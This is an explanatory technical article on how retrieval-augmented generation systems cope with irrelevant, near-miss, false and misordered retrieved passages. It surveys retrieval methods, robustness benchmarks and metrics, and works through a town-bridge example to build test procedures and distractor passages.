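# Robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to irrelevant, noisy and misordered documents

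## How retrieved documents reach the answer, and what can be wrong with them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds text in a document collection and a language model uses that text to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. A language model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training, which is hard to update or inspect. With RAG, an operator can replace the document index with a newer one without retraining the model, and a reader can look up the text behind an answer. The 2020 system was also more accurate on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. It gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model working without documents, even though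 that model was many times larger.

The weak point of retrieval-augmented generation is the search step, which returns documents even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Some of these documents may be off topic or out of date. The language model then writes its answer with them in its input, and the answer is sometimes worse than it would have been without any documents.

### From the collection to the prompt

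Suppose a small town puts its local-history archive behind such a system, and a visitor asks: "When did the town's second bridge open?"

Before users can ask questions, the operator has to cut the documents into passages, the units that the system searches and supplies. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title at the head of each. They had tried natural paragraphs first, but fixed lengths worked better. Cutting can separate information that is needed to answer a question. If one passage ends with "the second bridge" and the next begins "It opened in 1931", neither passage alone is enough to establish when the second bridge opened.

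The retriever then ranks the passages for the question. The older way is to match words. The standard formula, BM25, appears in *MultiReQA* (2020), a comparison of retrieval models for question answering. It gives a passage $D$ this score for a question $Q$ with the words $q_1, \dots, q_n$:

$$\text{score}(D,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IDF}(q_i) \cdot \frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

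Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $|D|$ is the passage's length and avgdl is the average passage length. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives more weight to words that few passages contain, so "bridge" counts for far more than "the". The setting $b$ controls how heavily the formula penalizes long passages, and $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word can add to the score. With $k_1 = 0.9$, the value that Karpukhin and colleagues used, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes exactly its IDF weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times that weight, ten contribute 1.74 times, and the contribution always stays below 1.9 times. The formula does not account for word order or synonyms.

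Embedding search, or dense retrieval, handles synonyms better. One neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers (768 of them, in the retriever that Karpukhin's team built), another does the same for the question, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Training raises this score for passages that answer a question and lowers it for others. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can then match a passage about the "villain" Sauron, which word matching would probably miss. On Natural Questions, the first 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% to 63.2%), whose annotators wrote questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Adding the two scores improved results on SQuAD and slightly worsened them on Natural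 Questions.

Embedding search is fast because the system computes every passage's embedding in advance, but this means that no model processes the question and passage together. A reranker is a second model that does so to rescore the retriever's first results. It is too slow to run on millions of passages.

The system keeps the first *k* passages (*k* is the retrieval depth), joins them to the question in a prompt, and the answering model writes the reply. The original design differed here in a way that matters for robustness. The model of Lewis and colleagues read each passage separately, and the system combined the resulting answer probabilities, weighting each by the retriever's confidence in the passage:

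$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a passage and $y$ the answer. A passage with a low retrieval score had little influence. Systems now usually put all *k* passages into one prompt, where no such weights apply, so any discounting of bad passages has to happen inside the answering model. That model also brings its parametric knowledge along. In the 2020 tests it answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the retrieval worked.

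### Five passages about a bridge

The second bridge opened in 1931. Among the archive's passages are these:

| Passage | Kind | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The town's second bridge opened in May 1931." | Gold passage | None |
| "The town's first bridge opened in 1887." | Near-miss passage | Right kind of fact, wrong bridge |
| "The second bridge opened in 1932, a year late." | Contradicting passage | A different answer to the same question |
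| "The second bridge rests on four stone piers." | Passage without the answer | Right bridge, no date |
| "Local potters fired red clay at low heat." | Random passage | Nothing to do with the question |

The near miss and the passage on the piers are both distractors, passages on the subject of the question that do not support the correct answer. Of the two, only the near miss contains a year that the model could copy. The contradicting passage is harder to handle because it does answer the question. On its own, it would count as sufficient context, meaning text with enough information for a plausible and definite answer, and nothing in its wording shows that the year is wrong. A prompt can also have a fault that is not in any single passage. For example, the passages may be in an order that puts the gold passage where the model makes poor use of it.

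These faults enter at different points, which affects who can fix them. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separates noise in the collection from noise introduced by the retriever and noise introduced in assembling the prompt. The 1932 passage is in the collection, so better search will not remove it. The 1887 passage is sound local history and becomes a fault only when the retriever returns it for this question. Bad ordering and a date cut off from its bridge come from how the text is handled.

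### Recall and precision

A retriever's recall at *k* is the share of questions for which at least one of the first *k* passages contains the answer, so the 78.4% above is recall at 20. Elsewhere in search engineering, recall usually means the fraction of all relevant documents found. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) defines precision at *k* as the average proportion of relevant passages among the first *k*.

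Suppose the retriever ranks the archive in this order: first bridge, stone piers, gold passage, 1932, pottery. At *k* = 1, recall and precision are both 0. At *k* = 3, recall is 1 and precision is one third. At *k* = 5, recall is still 1, but precision drops to one fifth. Raising *k* can never lower recall, so a builder who measures only recall will see no reason to stop raising it, even as more passages without the answer are added to the prompt.

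Both measures can mislead. If the evaluator only searches for the string "1931", a passage on a pottery that closed in 1931 counts as a success. Precision treats the pottery passage and the 1887 passage as equally wrong, though the 1887 passage is far more likely to influence the answer.

### Why a high score does not guarantee an answer

A retriever's score measures how closely a passage resembles the question. The sentence about the first bridge resembles the visitor's question in almost every word. The gold passage is slightly closer and should rank higher, but it might well have ranked below that sentence if the archivist had written "the crossing at Mill Lane took its first traffic in May 1931".

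Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, tested whether retrievers can distinguish a table that answers a question from tables that only resemble it. For each of 209 questions, they built a family of tables with nearly identical columns and content, only one of which held the answer. The best embedding retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of questions, but the right table first for only 18.2%. When it found the right family, it therefore picked the right table about 27% of the time, roughly what random choice would achieve. The tables were deliberately made easy to confuse, so this test is harder than searching most archives. But the pattern also appeared on 77 questions about naturally occurring tables, where another retriever ranked the right family first for 94.8% of questions and the right table first for 14.3%. On the original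 209 questions, adding a reranking step that judged whether each table could answer the question raised the share with the right table first from 18.2% to 57.4%. This suggests that much of the information needed to identify the right table was available, but similarity scoring did not capture it.

For prose, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) identified some of what raises the score instead. The study built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 questions for each kind of pair. Several widely used embedding retrievers scored a document higher when it was short, when the key sentence came early, when it repeated the name in the question, or when it spelled that name the same way. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, they scored a text that repeated the title but named no publisher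 above one that named Ubisoft among sentences about a Nigerian town. When several such biases were combined against the document containing the answer, it scored higher less than 10% of the time. Real passages seldom combine so many of these features, but short passages that repeat a name are common.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on retrieval that depended on numerical details. They averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%, and scored at chance on four-digit integers. The visitor's question contains no year, so this affects it less than it would a search for "the bridge that opened in 1931", which could easily return the one from 1887.

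### Where the concern comes from

Concern about misleading text predates RAG. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems that answer a question from a single Wikipedia paragraph, and added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made the sentence by changing names, numbers or adjectives in the question and attaching a false answer of the right type. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong system changed its answer from John Elway, which was correct, to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the test used whichever candidate sentence did the most harm. With one sentence picked at random, the systems still lost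 between 20 and 34 points, while people lost 3.4. Jia and Liang used the term overstability for the systems' inability to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

Irrelevant text can also lead large language models to wrong answers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark about a neighbor's trip to the bus station in a problem about fairground tickets. Prompted to work step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version tried for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. That model is several generations old, but Yang, Huang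 and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that later models were still significantly sensitive to irrelevant text. Earlier work on retrieval had found the same problem. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, gave the language model BERT factual questions along with a passage about a different person or thing that contained a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the passage and question ran together as one text, but by only 0.5 points when a separator kept them apart. They suspected that BERT could disregard the irrelevant passage because its training included judging whether two pieces of text belong together.

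### Two conditions for a robust system

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, turned the concern into a definition with two conditions. Relevant retrieved text should improve the model's performance, and irrelevant retrieved text should not hurt it. They tested Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on Natural Questions with one passage at a time. The prompt opened with a few worked examples, and the damage depended on whether those examples included passages of their own:

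| Passage supplied with the question | Correct, examples without passages | Correct, examples with top search results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| Top Google result | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| Low-ranked result | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Random passage | 28.2% | 17.2% |

The model met the first condition in both columns but came close to the second only in the left-hand column, perhaps because examples that always used their passage taught it to rely on any passage it was given. The type of error also depended on the type of bad passage. Yoran and colleagues inspected cases where retrieval had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and found the wrong answer in the passage 77% of the time for low-ranked results and 37% for random ones. In one real near miss, the question was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly without retrieval, but wrongly after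 receiving a passage about an actor named Jason who had played someone called Cooper.

The second condition compares the system with the same model working without documents, and it can miss harm if the comparison uses only accuracy. A model is unlikely to know when a small town's second bridge opened. Without passages, it may abstain (decline to answer), but with the near miss it may wrongly reply "1887". Accuracy is zero in both cases, even though the visitor gets a false date in the second. A measure that counts abstentions separately can detect this harm. One such measure is the distracting effect, the probability that a model answers when its only passage lacks the answer.

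The definition also leaves open what should happen when retrieval returns good and bad passages together, as it usually does. Dai and colleagues tested this on a small set of 500 Natural Questions items with Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards. The model answered 43.2% correctly when given only the gold passage. When nine noise passages were added, its accuracy fell to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the gold passage's position. That is about the same as the 23.6% it scored with no documents, even though recall at 10 was perfect.

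## Testing a system's tolerance of bad documents

Dai and colleagues ran a controlled test, choosing the gold passage and the nine noise passages themselves. In a controlled test, the tester decides what goes into the prompt, changes one thing at a time and records how the answers change. In a realistic test, the tester runs an ordinary retriever and gives the model whatever comes back. A controlled test can show which kind of passage causes errors, but not how often a retriever returns that kind. A realistic test measures how much worse a particular system's answers get, but good and bad passages vary together, so the cause is hard to identify.

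Researchers using the two designs have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a misleading passage for each test question and added it to the prompt. On the MuSiQue benchmark, whose questions require combining several facts, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models real search results and found them surprisingly robust.

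### A realistic test on 1,500 questions

Cao and colleagues drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires facts from more than one passage) and ASQA (whose answers draw on several sources). They searched 20 million Wikipedia passages, once with BM25 and once with an embedding retriever, and gave the models the top 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages. They put each set into the prompt in three orders: as ranked, reversed and shuffled. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge every answer against the reference.

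The study defines three metrics. Let $f(q,k,o)$ be the correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, and $f(q,0)$ its correctness with no passages. $Q$, $K$ and $O$ are the sets of questions, retrieval depths and orders. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them:

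$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|\,|O|}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\sum_{o} \mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\big]$$

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) is the share of cases in which the answer at one depth is at least as good as the answers at all smaller depths. The smallest depth has nothing to compare with, so the sum starts at the second:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,(|K|-1)\,|O|}\sum_{q}\sum_{i>1}\sum_{o} \mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o) \ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all}\ j<i\big]$$

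Retrieval order robustness (ROR) depends on how much correctness varies when the same passages appear in different orders:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\big(1 - 2\,\sigma_{o}[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation across the orders. It cannot exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1, so doubling it keeps the metric between 0 and 1.

### The metrics worked on one question

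Suppose a model answers a question correctly without documents. The tester then tries three depths in three orders, with these results:

| Order | 5 passages | 10 passages | 25 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ranked | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Reversed | Right | Right | Right |
| Shuffled | Wrong | Right | Right |

Seven of the nine answers are as good as the unaided one, so the no-degradation rate is 7/9, or 0.78. Size robustness uses six comparisons, two in each row. Only one fails, because the answer at 25 passages in the first row is wrong, so size robustness is 5/6, or 0.83.

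For order robustness, the tester reads down the columns. At 5 passages the scores are 1, 1 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.471, so the order score is 1 − 2 × 0.471, or about 0.06. The column for 25 passages gives the same result and the column for 10 passages scores 1, so the average is 0.37. With three orders and right-or-wrong marking, one wrong answer lowers the order score for a single question at a single depth from 1 to about 0.06, and no value in between is possible. An average of 0.90 therefore means that the order affected whether the answer was correct in about 11% of such cases.

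If the model had been wrong without documents, its no-degradation rate would have been 1 for the same table, because an answer that is already wrong cannot get worse. A model that answered every question wrongly under all conditions would score 1 on all three metrics, so the metrics mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

### What the averages hide

All 11 models scored above 0.8 on each metric, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 0.9. Accuracy generally rose with model size, but robustness did not. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust than the 70B version, mainly because it had a higher no-degradation rate. The 70B model answers more questions correctly without retrieved documents, so there are more correct answers that retrieval can turn wrong.

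Mistral-Large was more accurate than o3-mini without documents but less accurate with them. On about 14% of all questions, its answers with documents were worse than its unaided ones. For a model that can answer 60% of questions unaided, a loss of that size is nearly a quarter of the questions it could answer. Average accuracy hides these losses because gains on other questions offset them. For example, a system that ruins 14 answers in 100 and corrects 20 shows a gain of 6 points.

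Changing the number or order of passages also changed individual answers in ways the averages didn't show. Mistral-Large and GPT-4o became more accurate on average between 10 and 75 passages, but individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. The three orders gave similar averages, but picking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised accuracy considerably. No deployed system could do that, because it would need to know the correct answer. Any change to the prompt might also cause some of the switching, whether or not the order matters.

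Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to reduce the losses. OwnKnow first asks the model for an answer without documents, then includes that draft in the prompt with the passages. S2A asks the model to pick out the relevant passages, then has it answer from those alone. OwnKnow consistently improved robustness, probably because the draft anchored the final answer. But anchoring also makes corrections less likely, and the best accuracy models reached was sometimes lower with OwnKnow. S2A did not improve robustness, although a similar method had worked in earlier tests with artificial noise. The suggested reason is that irrelevant passages from real retrievers are harder to tell from useful ones than artificial noise is. S2A depends on telling them apart, and the model cannot recover a gold passage that it discarded in the first step.

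The basic prompt instructed models to always answer, using their own knowledge if the passages lacked the answer, so the study does not measure abstention.

### Benchmarks built from chosen passages

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, the first widely used controlled benchmark, which draws on recent news so that models cannot answer from memory. It has 600 basic questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with five documents each. The noise documents are distractors found by real searches. On the English questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 96.3% with no noise to 76.0% when four of the five documents were noise. False facts lowered accuracy far more. On questions that ChatGPT answered correctly 89% of the time unaided, it scored 9% when given documents containing a wrong answer, even though the prompt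 warned that documents might contain errors.

Those figures are now out of date. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, reran RGB and found that noise still hurt GPT-3.5 but did not reduce GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. False facts still reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 96% to 71%. Amamou and colleagues think the newer model resists noise because it has more built-in knowledge. That explanation also casts doubt on the test, because later models may answer questions about news from 2022 and 2023 from memory, without reading the documents. This problem is common. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports no significant gain from retrieval on several benchmarks, even when the search returned the right paragraphs, and concludes that models often already knew the answers.

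In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) replace the answer in the documents with another value of the same type, so that a model cannot answer correctly from memory. For example, they might change a bridge's opening year from 1931 to 1946, and only a model that uses the passage will answer 1946. They test each question with three such values. On around 30% of questions, Qwen2.5 models answered correctly for some values but not others, so testing only one value per question can mislead.

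PRGB also grades its noise documents by difficulty. Weak noise concerns unrelated subjects, moderate noise concerns closely related subjects, and hard noise consists of general statements that may conflict with the specific fact. With the total held at five noise documents, replacing weak noise with a harder mixture lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on the Chinese questions from 95.3% to 80.8%, while the 72B version lost less than 3 points. On the English questions, the 7B version lost 4.3 points and the 72B version lost 1.7.

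A model that follows a document contradicting its own knowledge succeeds in PRGB but fails RGB's false-fact test, so a builder has to decide which behavior the system needs. An assistant that answers from a company's current price list should follow the text, while one that searches the open web should sometimes disregard what it retrieves.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, let the tester set the proportions of four kinds of noise among ten documents: copies of the gold passage with a wrong answer put in, low-quality text, passages on the subject that don't help, and irrelevant passages. The benchmark has 7,468 simple questions and 3,925 that need several facts. On the simple ones, with a random mixture of noise, correctness changed as follows:

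| Model | No documents | All gold | 50% noise | 90% noise | All noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 44.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8% | 81.9% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 28.9% |

Both models performed fairly well until half the documents were noise, and then declined quickly. Even at 90% noise, with one gold passage among ten, they did slightly better than with no documents. With no gold passage, they could no longer answer about half of the questions they could answer without documents. The false copies did the most harm and the irrelevant passages the least.

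### Adding noise is different from removing evidence

RGB and Magic Mushroom both fix the number of documents, so each added noise document replaces a gold one. At 90% noise in Magic Mushroom, the model receives nine more bad documents and nine fewer copies of the answer. Part of the steep decline may come from having fewer copies of the answer.

The problem is clearer in a 2026 noise-injection study, Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Muthyam ran 500 questions from SQuAD through four configurations and replaced each retrieved passage, with a set probability, by a random one from the collection:

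| Chance of replacement | Gold source retrieved | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 0.548 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.485 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.442 |

F1 fell by 19% between the first and last rows, while the share of questions with the gold source fell by 21%. The answers got worse almost exactly in step with the missing evidence, so distraction by the increasing noise can explain little of the decline. The answering model was also FLAN-T5-base, a small model several generations old. The result fairly represents what happens when a search index decays, but it is poor evidence of how well models ignore random text.

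A better design keeps the retrieved passages and adds bad ones, so that any loss in performance comes from the additions. The evaluation of *RouteDRAG* (2026), a system for documents that combine text and images, keeps everything the retriever returned and adds unrelated units numbering between 10% and 50% of those retrieved.

### Why the two designs disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the bad passages contain and whether a good passage accompanies them. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, varied both. For each question they prepared a gold passage, a true passage about a different year, place or person, and a false passage giving the same wrong answer for the right one. They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer unaided. The figures are the share of those questions on which the model switched to the wrong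 answer:

| Misleading passage | On its own | With the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

Models would appear robust in a test that used only true near misses beside a gold passage, but not in one that used false passages alone. Wikipedia searches, like those of Cao and colleagues, often return the answer along with true passages that don't contain it. Zhang and colleagues found that the mixture of noise changed with the subject, the retriever and the number of passages, with no general trend. A realistic test represents only the collection it used, and a company archive full of superseded policies may be much harder for models than Wikipedia.

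The most recent model in these comparisons is Claude Opus 4.6, which Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested with four others on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. They built a collection with one correct reference article per question and twelve altered versions, and supplied the top five search results. Accuracy under four of the conditions was:

| Model | No documents | Correct articles only | Whole mixed collection | False articles only |
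|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% |

The models' scores are indistinguishable when the articles are correct but 47 points apart when they are false. Prior knowledge does not predict the ranking with false articles, since Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without any articles and fell much further with false ones. Opus 4.6 gained 16 points from the mixed collection and lost 4 from the false articles, so whether it looks robust or slightly fragile depends on which documents are used in the test.

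*RAGStress* also reports that replacing articles with uninformative filler lowered scores by at most 5 points. This result needs caution because Llama 3.1 8B averaged 94% with the filler and 42% with no documents, which is only possible if the filler still revealed the answer.

Summary figures can widen the disagreement further. Lee and colleagues report a drop of about 80% for their weakest model, but they combined eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which the lowest score dominates, and one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%, which is still severe.

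### A test procedure

A builder can combine the two designs by running the same questions under four conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The question alone | What the model already knows |
| Gold only | The question and the passages that answer it | Whether the model can use good evidence |
| Real retrieval | Whatever the system's retriever returns | What users will get |
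| Added distractors | The real results plus chosen bad passages | How much interference the system tolerates |

The questions should come from users where possible. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found recall at 5 of 0.82 to 0.90 on synthetic questions but only 0.53 to 0.55 on authentic ones. Some questions should have no answer in the collection, to test abstention. A few dozen questions are too few, since even 100 would give a margin of error of about 10 points when accuracy is near 50%, compared with 3.7 points for the 700 in *RAGStress*. The model, instructions and layout should stay the same throughout, because formatting changes alone can alter answers.

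In practice, the gold-only run comes first because it exposes faulty questions. When Tan and colleagues ran several strong models on their draft benchmark with no noise, multiple models failed on about 30% of the items, and people then had to check and correct those items.

Next, the builder should compare the no-retrieval and real-retrieval answers question by question, counting the answers that retrieval corrected separately from those it made wrong. For each wrong answer with real retrieval, the builder should then check whether the search missed the gold passage, the system found it but left it out of the prompt, or the model received it and still answered wrongly, as Muthyam does. Answers can also be lost before the search. When Muthyam cut documents into pieces of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded very short pieces, 23 of the 500 questions lost their answers.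 With pieces of 140 tokens, only 3 did.

For the last condition, the builder adds passages without removing any. Unrelated text alone makes the test too easy, so the additions should include near misses and copies of the gold passage with the answer changed. They should go both before and after the gold passage, because order affects the results. In *MisleadQA*, false passages misled models 38.1% of the time when they came first and 3.9% of the time when the gold passage came first.

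Scoring needs both a string match and a judge model, because they make different errors. A string match, which looks for the reference answer in the reply, would accept "either 1931 or 1932" for the second bridge and misses correct answers that are worded differently. In RGB, ChatGPT declined 24.7% of unanswerable English questions when scored by a search for the exact refusal sentence, but 45.0% when scored by a judge model. Judge models also make mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that their judge and GPT-4o agreed on 93% of 2,000 answers, and a 7% disagreement could hide a small difference between two systems. A person should read the answers on which the string match and the judge disagree.

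The builder should score each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, and report all three rates. Wang and colleagues roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable passages by telling models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. But most of that improvement came from models abstaining more often, and accuracy fell even when the gold passage was in the prompt.

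## Near-miss passages and how to measure the harm they do

The answer to the question about the second bridge is a year, and the passage about the first bridge contains one. A model given that passage can go wrong just by copying 1887, while a model given only the pottery passage would have to make up a date or recall one incorrectly. This fits the finding by Yoran and colleagues that search results led to copied wrong answers more often than random passages did.

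To reject the near miss, the model has to detect that it is about a different bridge. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 questions by asking their six models whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognized only 62.4% of true near misses as inapplicable, even though every passage stated which year, place or person it was about. In a separate request, each model answered the question with the near miss as its only passage. On questions they could answer unaided, the models switched to the near miss's answer 66.1% of the time when they had judged the passage applicable, and still did so 20.3% of the time when they had not. Passages about a different thing with the same name were the most misleading. In the full set of 959 questions, they misled models 73.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one group of passages about a different place.

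Near misses also get more of the model's attention than meaningless filler does. A language model gives every token in the prompt a score, then converts the scores into weights that set how much each token influences the next word. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured these scores in the few parts of Llama 3.1 8B that locate relevant text. Tokens in the gold passage scored 2 to 3 points above tokens in near misses, and 7 to 10 points above tokens in filler. The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so the average gap of 5.83 points between near misses and filler gives a near-miss token about 340 times the weight of a filler token.

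A gold token still gets 7 to 20 times the attention weight of a distractor token. If these figures carried over to a prompt with one gold passage and one distractor of equal length, the distractor would get only 5% to 12% of their combined weight. Lost attention matters more in the very long prompts that Gao and colleagues studied, where many distractors add up and the first tenth of them caused most of the harm. With a single near miss, the competing answer is a likelier cause of the error than lost attention.

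### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to score the harm that one passage can do. They show the model a question and a single passage that lacks the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the documents, not to use its own knowledge, and to reply NO-RESPONSE if the documents do not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is then

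$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If a model assigns NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.30 with the 1887 passage and 0.98 with the pottery passage, the passages' distracting effects are 0.70 and 0.02.

To compute the score, the tester puts NO-RESPONSE into the prompt as if the model had already replied, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads the probability the model assigned to the first token of that reply. The model doesn't generate anything, so the test takes little enough compute to run on thousands of passages. The tester must also check that each passage lacks the answer. Amiraz and colleagues removed passages that contained the reference answer and passages that a second model judged to imply it.

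They considered two other tests. One compares the model's answers with and without the passage, but its results depend on what the model knows. The other adds the passage to a prompt that already has a good one, but its results depend on what the good passage contains. Using a single passage and an instruction to abstain removes the effect of the good passage, but only partly removes the effect of what the model knows.

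### Where the score can mislead

The score counts every reply except NO-RESPONSE as distraction, including a correct answer from parametric knowledge. A model that knows who plays Jason on *General Hospital* may ignore the instruction and answer, which gives a harmless passage a high score. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, so the model's knowledge should raise all their scores similarly. This doesn't justify the fixed cutoffs they also use, since a passage may score above 0.8 simply because its question is easy. Ranking also stops working when a model almost never abstains. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so most of its scores were close to the maximum.

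Checking the probability of only one token can cause a different error. A model that abstains by writing "The documents do not say" may give NO-RESPONSE a low probability and so appear distracted. A builder can catch this by generating full replies for a sample of passages. Full replies also work for hosted models that don't reveal token probabilities, where the builder can ask the question many times and count how often the model answers.

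The score describes cases where retrieval has failed completely. In the study by Wang and colleagues, true near misses rarely misled models when the gold passage was also present. A high distracting effect is therefore stronger evidence of harm on questions where the search misses the answer than on questions where it finds the answer.

The scores also cluster at the extremes, so in practice the measure works more like a yes-or-no label than a scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, 72% of the scores were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and for the Qwen models about 90% were.

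### Finding and writing distractors

The simplest source of distractors is the system's own retriever. The tester runs a search, removes every passage that contains the answer, and keeps the highest-ranked passage that remains. This can fail in a small collection, where only one document may cover the subject.

Amiraz and colleagues also built an answer-skewed retriever, which looks for passages related to the question but not to its answer. It subtracts the embedding of the correct answer $a$ from the embedding of the question:

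$$E^{\text{sub}}(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Embedding search scores a passage by a dot product, so the new score of passage $p$ is

$$E_Q(q)^{\top}E_D(p) - \lambda\, E_D(a)^{\top}E_D(p)$$

Each passage's score is its similarity to the question minus $\lambda$ times its similarity to the answer. For the bridge question, a passage that resembles "May 1931" moves down the ranking, and the 1887 passage should be penalized less. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the search returned almost the same passages as an ordinary search. With $\lambda = 2$, it began returning off-topic passages, and the average distracting effect dropped to 0.08. $\lambda = 1$ worked best. A variant that removes only the part of the question's embedding that points in the answer's direction gave similar results.

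The other option is to have a language model write the passages. Amiraz and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few examples of each of four kinds. Applied to the bridge question, they might look like this:

| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question without answering it | "The town's first bridge opened in 1887." |
| Hypothetical | Describes an imagined situation with a different answer | "Had the steel come on time, the second bridge would have opened in 1929." |
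| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | "It is a myth that the second bridge opened in 1935." |
| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as uncertain | "The second bridge may have opened in 1933." |

Of the four generated types, modal statements had the highest average distracting effect and related-topic passages had the lowest. Real passages from a search were usually more distracting than generated ones. Taking the top wrong passage from a search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method. But for about 48% of questions, another method produced a more distracting one, so a test set built only from search results would often miss the hardest case.

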